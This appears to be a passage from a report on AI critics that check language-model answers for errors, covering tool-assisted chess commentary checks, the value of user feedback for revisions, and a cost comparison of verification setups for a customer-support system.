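When Qwen checked Mistral's trivia answers, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana also blame shared gaps in knowledge for this result. Shared gaps can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's uncertainty about the same answers had an AUROC of 0.766. Wording is another likely cause. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that a critic can assign a low probability to a correct answer because it predicted different words.

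### Tools and users

A tool can settle a question that both models would get wrong without it. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built a critic for chess commentary from GPT-5.4, a chess engine and more than 15 tools that report facts such as which squares a piece attacks. If a commentary claims that a queen on e4 attacks a bishop on b4, the critic can look up which squares the queen attacks instead of working them out from the position.

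The researchers tested the tools on a small sample of 29 claims that four experienced players had all confidently marked as wrong. The critic missed 6 of them (21%) with the tools and 14 (48%) without. The remaining errors came partly from the language model, which still has to choose the right tool and interpret the result. In some of the failures examined, the tool returned the correct facts and GPT-5.4 misread them. Tools also can't settle every claim, such as whether a plan makes good strategic sense.

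Users can supply information where no such tool exists. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted 2,000 errors in answers to difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. One error removed the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. Two models then revised the answers, with or without simulated feedback on how to fix them. The researchers ran a similar test on 1,000 real complaints from chat logs. The table gives the share of problems fixed.

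| Reviser and data | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

Even vague feedback helped. On a smaller set of planted errors, Qwen fixed 59.5% when told only that something was wrong and 65.9% when told what the problem was but not how to fix it.

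A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the revisions without seeing the feedback. When only the revision with feedback had fixed a planted error, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred that revision in 54.6% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 80.8% for Qwen. For real complaints, the figures were 34% and 54%. A developer relying on these verdicts could easily have concluded that feedback was not worth collecting.

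The results for planted errors are more reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged which problems were fixed, this time with the feedback in view, and it agreed well with people on planted errors but only weakly on real complaints. The planted errors also provide evidence of a shared blind spot, because Gemini 3 Flash was worse at recognising repairs that it could not have made alone. When it judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the fixed version 87.7% of the time for errors that Flash itself had been able to fix without feedback, but 72.2% for errors that Flash had fixed only with feedback.

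Real user feedback needs filtering. A model classified only 47.9% of the complaints as ones that would also apply to other people asking the same question. The rest included personal preferences, such as wanting a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Users also won't report errors they don't notice, and someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer may struggle to notice a wrong one.

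### Which checks to buy first

Suppose a company runs a system that answers customers' questions from its manuals, and 100 of every 1,000 claims in the answers are unsupported. The company could buy a better critic, show its current critic the relevant passages, or add a second critic from another company.

The results in the table are estimates based on Kumar and colleagues' balanced accuracies and false-alarm rates (43% without the source and 15% with it). The last row assumes that the second critic is as accurate as the first, their errors have a 0.42 correlation, and the system flags a claim if either critic objects.

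| Check | Unsupported claims caught, out of 100 | Supported claims flagged, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, claim only | About 58 | About 390 |
| One critic with passages | About 72 | 135 |
| Two critics with passages | About 84 | About 200 |

For the last row, if each critic misses a share $q$ of the unsupported claims, both miss

$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q) = 0.28^2 + 0.42 \times 0.28 \times 0.72 \approx 0.16.$$

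If the two critics made mistakes independently, only 8% of the errors would get past both. The correlation comes from a different task, so the exact numbers matter less than the comparison. Showing the critic the passages catches about 14 more errors and removes about 250 false alarms, with no extra model calls. Adding the second critic catches about 12 more errors but doubles the calls and adds about 65 false alarms.

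The company should therefore start with the passages, number their sentences and require a citation for every complaint. It can then add simple programs to check claims that don't need a language model's judgement, such as whether a part number or price in the answer appears in the cited passage. The critic's surprise is a lower priority, because on trivia questions with a passage neither of the critic's signals did much better than the generator's own uncertainty.

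The company should next pay people to check a random sample of answers against the manuals, including answers that the critic accepted, and to investigate customers' complaints. This will reveal errors in the manuals, which a critic that trusts the passages will miss. It will also produce a collection of errors that the system missed. Until the critic does well on that collection, the company should send the critic's complaints to a person and not let the generator revise answers automatically.

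The company can then test several candidates for second critic on the same collection, including models from the generator's own family. It should pay for a second critic only if the additional errors that critic catches are worth the time staff will spend on its false alarms.
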